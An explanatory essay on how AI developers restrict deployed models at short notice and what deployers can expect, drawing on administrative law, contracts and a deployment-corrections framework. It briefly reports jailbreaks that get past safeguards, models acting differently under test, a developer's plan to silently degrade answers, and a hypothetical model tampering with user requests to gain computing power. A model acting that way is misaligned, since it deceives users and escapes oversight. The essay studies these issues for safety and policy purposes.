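# Urgent Changes to AI Safety Restrictions and Predictability for Deployers

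## Who sets the rules for AI models, and why the rules sometimes change overnight

Most people use large AI models through a chain of companies. The developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains the model and sets the rules for its use. A deployer is a business or public body that builds a product or service on that model. The end user is whoever uses the product, often without knowing whose model it runs on. The deployer usually has no copy of the model. Its software sends each request over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), to computers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and gets an answer back, so whoever controls those computers can change the rules between one request and the next.

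In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small firm sells software to hospitals. When a patient's blood results come in, the software sends them to a developer's model with the relevant notes, and the model drafts a summary for the doctor. The firm is the deployer and the doctor is the end user. The patient never uses the software but also has a stake in it. The firm has tested its product on one model and made promises to hospitals based on those tests. If the developer decides on a Friday that the model will stop answering questions about toxicology, the firm may find out from a doctor on Monday.

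The EU's AI Act uses different terms for the same chain. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the developer is a "provider", the software firm is a "downstream provider", and the hospital is a "deployer" because it uses the finished system under its own authority.

Governments can also impose rules on AI models. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model then three days old, and Anthropic shut it off for all users. If a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, later restrictions are largely unenforceable, as *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out. The hospital firm's problem arises only with models that stay on someone else's machines.

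### The forms a restriction takes

A restriction is any limit a developer puts on a model. The simplest kind is a usage policy, which lists what people may and may not do with the model. Developers make it binding through their terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared 30 developers' policies in 2024 and found that eight ruled out uses such as legal, medical and financial advice. Such a clause could have applied to the hospital firm, unless the firm had negotiated its own contract. A developer can publish a new policy in an afternoon, but to enforce it, someone has to notice a breach and then limit or close the account. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

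A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that checks each request as it arrives, along with the model's output, and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes setting classifiers with a deliberate margin, so that they also block requests that are probably harmless. A harmless request that gets blocked is called a false positive. A new classifier can take effect for every deployer as soon as the developer switches it on, but building one takes longer. In June, Anthropic needed a little over two weeks to train a replacement that closed a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

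Instead of refusing a blocked request, the developer can pass it to a less capable fallback model that poses less risk. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its fallback was the older Claude Opus 4.8; by August, biology requests were going to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the details for engineers at a firm like the hospital supplier. A refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, with a field that marks it as a refusal and usually another that names the category, such as "bio". Software that checks only for errors will miss it. The firm can choose up to three fallback models or accept a default routing that Anthropic keeps on its servers and can alter without any change to the firm's code. The response names the model that answered, but this helps only if the firm's software reads that field.

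AI developers can even change what they charge for refusals. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, deployers at launch paid nothing for a request that the model refused before producing any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in the biology category to discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale.

Limited access restricts who may use a model at all. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it only to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A developer can remove a customer from such a list in moments, but vetting a new one takes much longer. The list can also determine who keeps full service during an incident. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which a developer cuts back service to everyone except safety-critical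 customers it approved beforehand. The hospital firm would want to be on that list before an incident.

The most drastic form is withdrawal, which takes the whole model out of service and can happen within hours. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, though O'Brien and colleagues note that few products depended on either by then. They expect companies to grow more reluctant to withdraw a model as more customers build on it. They also list milder tools, such as capping the number of requests and limiting the other software a model may operate.

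AI developers tend to tighten restrictions faster than they loosen them. Fable 5 launched on June 9 with almost all biology requests blocked. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic needed until August 7 to narrow the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company's staff rewrote the classifier's written rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the system and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks then fell by about 85%, and users could now expect help with requests such as reading lab results.

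An average is a poor guide to how often safeguards will affect a particular deployer. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, including people writing code or reading contracts. The hospital firm sends only blood results, so it would have been blocked far more often.

### Why dangers come to light after release

Developers test models before release, but the tests miss things. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, so developers should repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards when new information appears. Later evidence has mostly strengthened their case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that reliable testing before release had become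 harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. Test teams also can't try everything that users will. In one of the report's examples, researchers got past some models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

A model can also become more dangerous after release without anyone retraining it, because people connect it to new tools or wrap it in software that lets it plan and act over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. In response to feedback, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Programs that run the model in a loop used to stall a few minutes into each hour, but now they become practical. Startups sell them widely, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The model has not changed since it passed its tests,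 and it had been in safe commercial use for a long time.

Some people also attack the safeguards on purpose, either to misuse the model or to help repair it. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a narrower method found by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so developers should expect discoveries like this regularly.

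### Capability, safeguard, misuse

A developer may learn that the model has a new capability, that a safeguard has a flaw, or that someone is already misusing the model. The difference matters to deployers because each discovery tends to call for a restriction of a different scope.

A developer may restrict a model after discovering that it has a new capability. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in gene-therapy design. The model outperformed specialised protein systems, even though nobody had explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic discovered this before release and cited it when explaining why it blocked most biology and chemistry requests from the first day. If it had made the discovery a month after release, the same block would have affected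 products already in use. Such restrictions start out broad because nobody yet knows exactly which requests draw on the new skill.

A hole in a safeguard is mainly a flaw in the barrier around the model. The developer may have known about the capability for months and believed it was out of reach. Holes vary widely in what they expose. The Amazon researchers' method got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic investigated, it found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and did so after the withdrawal. When a hole is first discovered, the developer may not know how serious it is. The repair can be narrow, but it usually has side effects. The new classifier blocked the reported technique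 in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

Evidence of actual misuse shows that the danger is real. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Such evidence often identifies particular accounts, which the developer can block without restricting the hospital firm. If the method is easy to copy, the developer may need broader restrictions.

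### Notice and its price

If the developer gave the hospital firm thirty days' warning of a tighter biology classifier, the firm would have time to test its product on the fallback model, tell hospitals what to expect, and arrange for doctors to read the results unaided where the weaker model fell short. It could also object, perhaps by showing the developer that the draft classifier blocks routine potassium readings, which the developer's staff might never have tested.

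During those thirty days, anyone who had found the vulnerability could keep exploiting it, and a detailed announcement might lead others to it. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. The choice is especially awkward for AI restrictions because each option harms different people. A sudden block disrupts deployers and their users, while a delay exposes others to a cyberattack or something worse. The developer makes the decision but bears only part of the harm in either case.

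### What American administrative law has to offer

US government agencies have faced much the same choice since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. They write rules that businesses must follow and plan around, and they sometimes decide that a rule is too urgent to delay. The comparison has limits because a company is not a government. But agencies have left a long public record of their urgent decisions and the reasons for them, and courts have reviewed many of those reasons. AI developers have no comparable record yet.

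The usual procedure is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites anyone interested to submit data, views or arguments. It must consider these comments before issuing the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016, updated 2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the procedure gives people fair warning and a hearing, and gives the agency a chance to avoid errors.

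The agency must then generally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, according to the text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* published by the National Archives. A separate law extends this to 60 days for a major rule, broadly one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more. The wait is meant to give people time to adjust their behaviour, according to the Congressional Research Service, which draws on case law. A rule that relieves a restriction can take effect without the wait. Likewise, the hospital firm would have little reason to want a month's warning before its blocked requests were allowed.

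An agency may legally skip these steps for good cause. It may omit notice and comment if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it must include that finding and brief reasons in the rule itself. It may also waive the 30-day delay for good cause. Some courts treat the two waivers separately and require a stronger justification for skipping comment than for skipping only the delay. Courts make the final decision on whether an agency had good cause.

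An agency that claims good cause can still hear from the public. *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, names two main ways to do so. One is the direct final rule, which suits matters that nobody is likely to dispute. The agency publishes the rule with a future effective date and withdraws it if anyone files an adverse comment before that date, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency can then start again with an ordinary proposal or drop the idea.

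Agencies use interim final rules in emergencies, and these rules are the closest equivalent to a classifier that an AI developer switches on overnight. An interim final rule is binding from the day it is published, and the agency takes comments while it is in force. The agency typically promises to answer the significant comments and issue a revised final version, but the interim rule is as binding as any other until it does.

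## What predictability means for a company that builds on an AI model

A deployer that complains that a developer's rules are unpredictable may mean one of four things: it had no warning of a change; the rules change so often that its tests are always out of date; the wording doesn't make clear which uses the developer permits; or it can't tell whether a restriction has affected the answer it just received. A developer can avoid three of these problems and still have the fourth.

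Suppose a developer blocks toxicology questions overnight, describes exactly what it blocks, labels every refusal, and then leaves the rule unchanged for two years. The only thing missing is advance notice, so the hospital firm would have a very difficult first weekend, but afterwards it would know what to expect from the model.

Deployers can lack stability even when they get generous notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of planned retirements, shows that every notice it issued in 2026 ran for 60 to 62 days. The announcements are clear, and requests to a retired model fail, so nobody can overlook the change. But Claude Opus 4.1 was retired exactly a year after the date in its model name. A firm that needs three months to test a medical product on each new model would spend a quarter of such a year testing.

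Unclear wording alone can leave a company unsure what it may build. Until 2025, Anthropic's rules on law enforcement were public and stable, but they contained so many exceptions for back-office and analytical tools that, as the company later admitted, customers sometimes struggled to work out what was allowed.

A developer can also publish a clear rule on the day it releases a model and then hide each use of the rule. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without notice to the user.

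An urgent danger gives a developer a good reason to change a rule without advance notice, and sometimes to change it again a week later. It is a much weaker reason to word the rule vaguely, except perhaps in the first hours, when nobody knows which requests are dangerous. It is harder to say whether urgency can ever justify hiding a restriction.

### Relying on a capability and relying on a promise

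The hospital firm relies on the model to summarise blood results because its own tests went well. It may also rely on the developer's statement that customers will get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. The developer has committed to giving that notice, but it has made no commitment about summarising blood results.

The contracts reflect this difference. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard agreement for business customers, the service comes "as is" and "as available", and customers must judge for themselves whether the model's outputs suit their purpose. If a new classifier stops the model from discussing potassium levels, the firm loses something valuable that it had no contractual right to. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement went a little further by warranting that the service would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". That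 warranty covered documented features, but probably not skills that the firm had discovered for itself. The next version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

Developers bear some responsibility when deployers rely on a capability, because they advertise what their models can do and want companies to build on them. A developer that knows hundreds of products depend on a capability has a reason to warn their makers of changes, whatever the contract requires. The strength of that reason depends partly on the capability. If a product works only because a safety classifier has a gap, its maker can't expect much patience when the developer closes the gap. The hospital firm's requests were harmless, so it has a better claim to a warning and a quick repair.

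A promised retirement date gives deployers only limited predictability. Anthropic now lists Fable 5's retirement as "Not sooner than June 9, 2027", in a column headed "Tentative retirement date". That date does not protect against a sudden shutdown like the one the US government caused in June 2026, and Anthropic can heavily restrict a model without retiring it.

A developer can also shorten the notice it promises. In a version of its *Model Deprecations* list from about September 2024, Anthropic offered at least six months' notice for most models and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. It gave roughly six months' notice for the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, but in August 2025 it gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 about eleven weeks. The promised minimum is now 60 days. A deployer that had planned its testing around six months would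 have had to notice that the period had shrunk.

### What the contracts promise

Anthropic can update its commercial terms at any time, but an update takes effect "30 days after the updates are posted" or after the customer otherwise receives notice. The usage policy is part of those terms, so the 30-day period appears to apply to it too. Only updates made in response to changes in law or regulation take effect immediately. Anthropic also offers to email customers when it revises either document.

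The notice requirement has no exception for safety, but Anthropic hardly needs one because it can tighten a classifier without changing the contract. Under the standard terms, the hospital firm can therefore expect a month's warning of a new sentence in the usage policy. It has no comparable promise for a technical change that blocks half its requests, though such a change matters more to most deployers.

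OpenAI's 2025 agreement came closer to dealing with this. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI had to notify the customer by email, and the customer then had five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. A stricter classifier could have qualified, though the two sides might have disagreed about what "materially" meant. The clause didn't require OpenAI to send the email before the update, and the right to terminate helps a deployer only if a competing model can do the job.

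Both companies have also kept the right to cut customers off quickly. Anthropic may suspend access to some or all of its services if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", if a customer breaks the rules, or if the law forbids it to continue. The same clause also allows suspension for a commercial reason, "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Anthropic promises to make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is resolved, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

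OpenAI's 2025 suspension clause allowed the company to limit or suspend service where necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", and to do so "without prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary". But OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" the restriction to the emergency, a duty that Anthropic's suspension clause lacks. Neither clause set a deadline for lifting a suspension.

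Deployers who build inside a developer's own product can have even less protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow the company to remove a GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has customised, "at any time for any reason without notice".

Providers make their most precise promises about planned retirement, and the terms depend on where a deployer buys the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods for their direct customers. Cloud companies that resell models often set their own. AWS's *Model lifecycle* contains the current rules for Amazon's Bedrock platform. Microsoft published a minimum period in 2025, and Google (2026) included a longer one in cloud terms filed with a UK government marketplace. Microsoft separately describes what it may do about a model with security problems.

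| Company | Ordinary notice | Exception for urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None in the retirement policy; the suspension clause still applies |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised and image models; previews may get as little as 2 weeks | "Unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline" |
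| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models, in Microsoft's 2025 policy | "emergency retirement with shortened notice", in Microsoft's provision on security |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model, for those launched since September 7, 2026 | OpenAI's safety and compliance exceptions carry over to GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | At least 12 months before ending a service without a similar replacement | Changes needed to "address a material security risk", comply with law or avoid a substantial economic or technical burden |

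In every case, the company that wants to move quickly also decides whether the exception applies, and it might not announce that it has used one. OpenAI gave GPT-5 six months, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, and listed no reason. Users of those two models can't tell from the list whether OpenAI had a safety or compliance concern or classes the models differently.

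Google's exception for economic burdens covers much more than emergencies. Amazon used to promise that a model would stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months, under the earlier policy in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, but Bedrock now sets no minimum period of its own for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Retirement dates can also move in the deployer's favour. Google Cloud had listed Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement on June 17, 2026, but in April it moved the date to October 16, according to its *Vertex AI release notes*. Firms still testing a replacement would have welcomed the extra time, though those that had rushed to finish might have wanted earlier notice.

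### An ordinary policy change

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy revision followed the normal process at a normal pace. The company announced it on August 15 and put it into force on September 15 (*Usage policy update*, 2025).

Part of the revision tightened the rules. AI models had become better at acting on their own, for instance by writing and running code, and Anthropic had found people using them for cybercrime. The company added a section listing forbidden attacks on computers and networks, while still supporting security work such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. It also published separate guidance with examples of what the policy prohibits when a model acts as an agent.

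Other changes loosened or clarified the restrictions. After users said that a ban on all lobbying and campaign content blocked legitimate policy research and civic education, Anthropic replaced it with a ban on deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Anthropic also clarified the confusing passage on law enforcement without changing which uses were allowed. It explained that its extra requirements for high-risk uses, which include human review and telling people that they are dealing with AI, apply when consumers see the output. A company selling contract analysis to other businesses could then tell that those requirements didn't apply to it.

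The whole update took effect in September, including the parts that gave customers more freedom, so a civic education company had to wait for permission that Anthropic had already decided to give. The delay probably did little harm, but it had no obvious purpose, since customers don't need time to prepare for the end of a ban.

The month before the new cybersecurity section took effect gave security companies time to check their products against its list of prohibited uses. Anthropic had drawn on user feedback in writing the revision, but the announcement didn't invite comments on a draft, so companies were adapting to a finished text. The wait carried little risk because Anthropic was mostly spelling out prohibitions, and criminals already know that writing malware isn't allowed.

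### What sudden changes cost deployers

No one seems to have published a systematic measurement of what deployers lose when a developer changes a model or its restrictions without warning. Most of the evidence is individual complaints.

One example is Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. The website AI Hackers reports that in June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, and that Windsurf had to ask its users to supply their own Claude accounts. The report is second-hand and gives no figure for lost revenue. It also presents the cut-off as part of a pattern of blocking competitors, so it is evidence about short notice in general and only indirectly about safety restrictions.

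In a developer forum thread, *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a business describes preparing to launch a product on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had chosen for its price. After a break in the project, it discovered that Google would retire the model in two months. The writer feared paying many times more, and another user replied that Google had a newer model in the same range. Google Cloud typically sets a retirement date when it releases a model, so the warning had probably been available for some time before the business saw it.

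The contracts may help explain why nobody has better numbers. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for lost profits and limit its general liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the hospital firm loses a contract because of an overnight block, it absorbs the loss, and the developer may never hear about it.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card described safeguards meant to make Fable 5 less useful to customers developing frontier AI models, for example by designing specialised chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these would "not be visible to the user", according to the original wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you,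 you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

Fable 5 would give a worse answer to such a request instead of refusing it or passing it to an older model. Anthropic named three possible methods: altering the prompt before the model processed it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model.

Anthropic gave its reasons in its *System Card* (2026). It feared speeding up other developers who were building similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical safeguard would also work against people willing to break those terms.

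Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, roughly three in ten of their requests would have received weakened answers. The share would be lower if they were heavier users than average, as they probably were. No organisation could tell from the model's answers whether it was affected.

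The objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Willison, a software developer, disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to serve its maker's goals.

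Other critics would also have objected to a visible restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would widen its lead because it would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about scientists who use AI methods to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the safeguard was narrow and would not affect the vast majority of AI research.

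Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that lets large developers behave like monopolists. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were competitive, but that the secrecy was a serious mistake.

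By June 11, Anthropic had dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction, and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now get the same visible treatment as those for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and noted the change at the front. A spokesperson warned Goldman that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

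The visible version was in one respect harsher for deployers using the API, because by default a flagged request now got no answer instead of a poor one. Anthropic gave almost no notice of that change either. Most deployers would probably still prefer the visible version, because their software can react to a labelled refusal but not to an answer that is quietly worse.

### Whether a hidden restriction can be justified

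Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's argument for secrecy, which was better than the outcry suggested. When a safeguard is visible, each refusal shows an attacker that one wording failed, so the attacker can try variations until something gets through. To withstand this, the developer has to make the classifier robust, which takes time, and may have to block many harmless requests. A hidden safeguard reveals much less, so the developer can aim it narrowly and release the model sooner. If that is right, secrecy spares many honest users from being blocked by mistake, a problem that Fable 5's broad biology block had shown to be real.

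A hidden safeguard can mislead the honest users it catches by mistake. If a developer visibly blocks the hospital firm's request, the doctor knows to read the results unaided, but if the model silently produces a weaker summary, the doctor may rely on it. A few hidden mistakes could easily do more harm than a larger number of visible ones.

Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. A user who gets a weakened answer will probably conclude that the model is bad at the subject, and won't report a block they never saw. The developer therefore loses one of its best ways to find its mistakes. Anthropic expected "very few false positives", but outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

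Hiding a safeguard may not work well against the people it is meant for. A rival AI developer has engineers and test suites, so it could compare Fable 5's work on training systems with another model's and would have a fair chance of noticing a problem. A small company with one programmer would be unlikely to notice. A hidden safeguard might therefore slow down a capable opponent for a few weeks and mislead everyone else for much longer.

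Secretly weakening some answers also creates doubt among users whose answers are never weakened. Once they know that a developer sometimes does this, any poor answer on a related subject looks suspicious. The developer could avoid this by concealing the policy too, but then nobody could challenge it. Critics got Anthropic to reverse its policy within two days only because the company had disclosed it.

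A general warning in the contract doesn't solve the problem, because the hospital firm needs to know whether Anthropic altered the specific answer on the doctor's screen. In the copy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, Anthropic reserves the right to "block or modify model outputs". The firm can learn from this only that Anthropic might alter an answer someday.

Anthropic's own choices also count against the argument. It made its biology and cybersecurity safeguards visible from the first day, although the danger there is more direct than the danger of helping a competitor. It could reply that it had worked on those classifiers for longer. But developers can discourage probing in other ways, such as keeping the details of how a classifier works private, blocking accounts that keep testing it, or charging for refused requests, as Anthropic later did for biology.

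Secrecy is easier to defend when a developer has evidence that a particular account is being used for an attack and doesn't want to alert its owner during an investigation. The restriction would then affect only one suspect, and the developer could limit it to a few days and keep a record for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's safeguard, by contrast, covered every customer, and the company was unsure how serious the danger was.

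## When waiting is too dangerous

A danger is urgent if waiting out the notice period would make things noticeably worse. A developer that normally gives thirty days' notice should therefore ask what harm is likely in those thirty days that an immediate restriction would prevent.

A notice period is dangerous if people can obtain what they need to cause harm during it, even if the harm itself comes later. Someone who gets a usable pathogen design from a model in the second week might need a year to use it, but blocking the model in week five won't take the design back. O'Brien and colleagues point out that once a user has widely circulated such a design, the developer can no longer contain that incident and can only stop others from getting the same help.

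Some serious dangers aren't urgent. O'Brien and colleagues mention harms that build up slowly, such as a society becoming more vulnerable as jobs disappear in critical industries. That could be among the worst effects of AI, but waiting another thirty days would hardly change it, and the developer could use that time to listen to the companies involved. A danger also isn't urgent if it depends on something the developer hasn't done yet. If a model would become dangerous only when connected to laboratory equipment, the developer can postpone the connection and consult for as long as it likes.

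Other discoveries create urgency but pose little danger. A jailbreak can spread across social media in an afternoon without giving people anything useful. Anthropic doesn't try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the model's standing instructions, because the company publishes those instructions itself. It also describes "minor" jailbreaks, which only unlock probably harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. A developer may feel great pressure to act on an embarrassing public discovery of this kind, but it would be a poor reason to disrupt the hospital firm's weekend with a sudden change.

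A developer can make emergencies rarer by blocking more borderline requests in ordinary times. A new jailbreak is then less likely to produce anything dangerous, so the developer can more often wait safely. But deployers then face more false positives every day, and some might prefer an occasional emergency.

### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of surprise

The decision comes down to a comparison between two costs. A developer should skip notice if

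p × r × h × D + t > L + E

where

- p is the chance that the danger is real
- r is the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent
- h is the harm per day if the danger is real
- D is the number of days of notice
- t is the extra harm that notice would cause by tipping off misusers
- L is the added loss to deployers from having no notice
- E is the cost of mistakes that comments would have caught

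The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the harm from acting without warning. L covers only the loss added by the lack of notice. If the developer is going to block toxicology questions anyway, the hospital firm will eventually lose that function with or without a warning. Without one, it also loses the month of use it would still have had and the chance to prepare doctors before Monday morning. L should also include what doctors and patients lose. The block on routine potassium readings, which a comment could have prevented, belongs in E. The comparison is only about timing, so it assumes that the restriction is worth having in the end.

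In this invented example, a danger would do $2 million of harm a day if real, and a broad classifier would prevent 80% of it. The notice period is 30 days, notice wouldn't tip anybody off, and L and E total $8 million. If there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, waiting costs 0.3 × 0.8 × $2 million × 30, or $14.4 million, which is more than $8 million, so the developer should act at once. If the chance is only 10%, waiting costs $4.8 million and the developer should give notice. The two sides are equal at a chance of one in six, so staff who can't agree whether the chance is 25% or 40% don't need to settle that before switching the classifier on.

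Now suppose the developer can build a narrower classifier that blocks only the requests closest to the danger. It prevents 60% of the harm, but because it doesn't affect most deployers, L and E together fall to $1.6 million. Even at a 10% chance, waiting costs $3.6 million, so the developer can justify switching on the narrow classifier immediately. The same is true at any chance above about 4%.

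If there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, both classifiers prevent more harm than they cost, but the narrow one is the better emergency measure. Over the month it prevents $10.8 million of expected harm at a cost of $1.6 million, a net gain of $9.2 million, compared with $6.4 million for the broad one. The broad one would prevent another $3.6 million of harm but cost another $6.4 million. The developer should therefore switch on the narrow classifier today and give deployers notice of the broader restrictions. With these numbers, the broad classifier is worth imposing immediately only if the danger is more likely real than not.

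Notice can also be shorter than usual. At a 30% chance, each day without the broad classifier costs $480,000 in preventable harm. The first day of notice might be worth that much if deployers use it to set up a fallback model and warn their customers, but a twentieth day probably isn't.

### From blocking one account to shutting down the model

O'Brien and colleagues built their 2023 framework around this choice between broad and narrow restrictions. Drawing on cybersecurity incident response, they sorted the measures a developer can take on a deployed model into five groups. They describe a toolbox of measures that developers can combine, but the groups also range roughly from mild to severe.

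| Restriction | What the developer can do | What the hospital firm might experience |
|---|---|---|
| On particular users | Block suspect accounts, or serve only approved ones | Nothing, unless service shrinks to an approved list that leaves it out |
| On frequency | Cap requests, end users or applications | A queue of blood results at busy times |
| On capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can handle at once, stop customers from retraining it | Refusals, or summaries that miss parts of a long patient history |
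| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software | Loss of the whole product if the ban covers medicine |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off or destroy it, possibly barring its return until an independent review | A switch to another system or to doctors working unaided |

The order of severity depends on who is affected. For most customers, a ban on high-stakes uses is milder than a shutdown, but for the hospital firm the two have the same effect.

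Blocking the misuser's account is usually the least disruptive option if the developer can find it. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are easier to identify than people who use a product built by a customer. If the developer can't tell which of a chatbot's end users is the misuser, it may have to restrict the whole chatbot. A deployer that can identify its own users and cut one off within the hour gives the developer a reason not to restrict the others.

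Narrow measures sometimes fail. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model from another company to get past a developer's filters faster than the developer's staff can repair them. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack, so it withdraws the model completely. Under the rule, the approved list would have disrupted deployers much less, but r would have been close to zero.

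In another case, a model starts giving many users answers unrelated to their questions from 1 a.m. onward. When users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small list of essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security staff have concluded that someone is tampering with customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so they follow a written plan and shut the model down on their own authority. The model itself later turns out to have been doing the tampering, to get more computing power for a task a user had given it. Nobody could have worked out L and E at that hour, but the company had already decided which signs would justify a shutdown and who could order one.

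O'Brien and colleagues also separate containing an incident from repairing its cause. Containment has to be quick, but a repair may require changes to the model and long testing, partly to check that it hasn't caused new problems. This suggests that even in a real emergency, only the containment measure needs to arrive without warning. While preparing the permanent repair, the developer will usually have weeks to tell deployers what it will look like.

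### Fallbacks for deployers

Deployers can reduce L before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on backup arrangements with their customers, especially where an interruption could hurt someone. The backup might be a place on the approved list, a return to an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. They want contracts to require such plans and to state that the developer may restrict the model in an emergency. They also suggest an exception to any uptime guarantee, so that a developer doesn't rush a dangerous model back into service to avoid breaking its contracts.

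When an incident happens, the developer should first contact safety-critical customers, probably including the hospital firm. An email and a public announcement are enough for individual subscribers. O'Brien and colleagues also mention possible refunds or service credits, and recommend that developers work out those costs before release so that concerns about money don't delay a necessary restriction.

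If good fallbacks cut L and E from $8 million to $4 million in the earlier example, the broad classifier passes even at a 10% chance. Well-prepared deployers therefore make it easier for a developer to justify restricting them overnight, but each surprise restriction also costs them less.

An older model isn't always a safe fallback. In the overnight case, the company refuses to bring back earlier versions until it knows whether they would behave the same way. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so moving to a competitor might only give the hospital firm a few more days. The firm's only fallback that doesn't share a weakness with the model is a doctor who still reads blood results often enough to be good at it. For a few tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely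 on any fallback.

### When notice helps the wrong people

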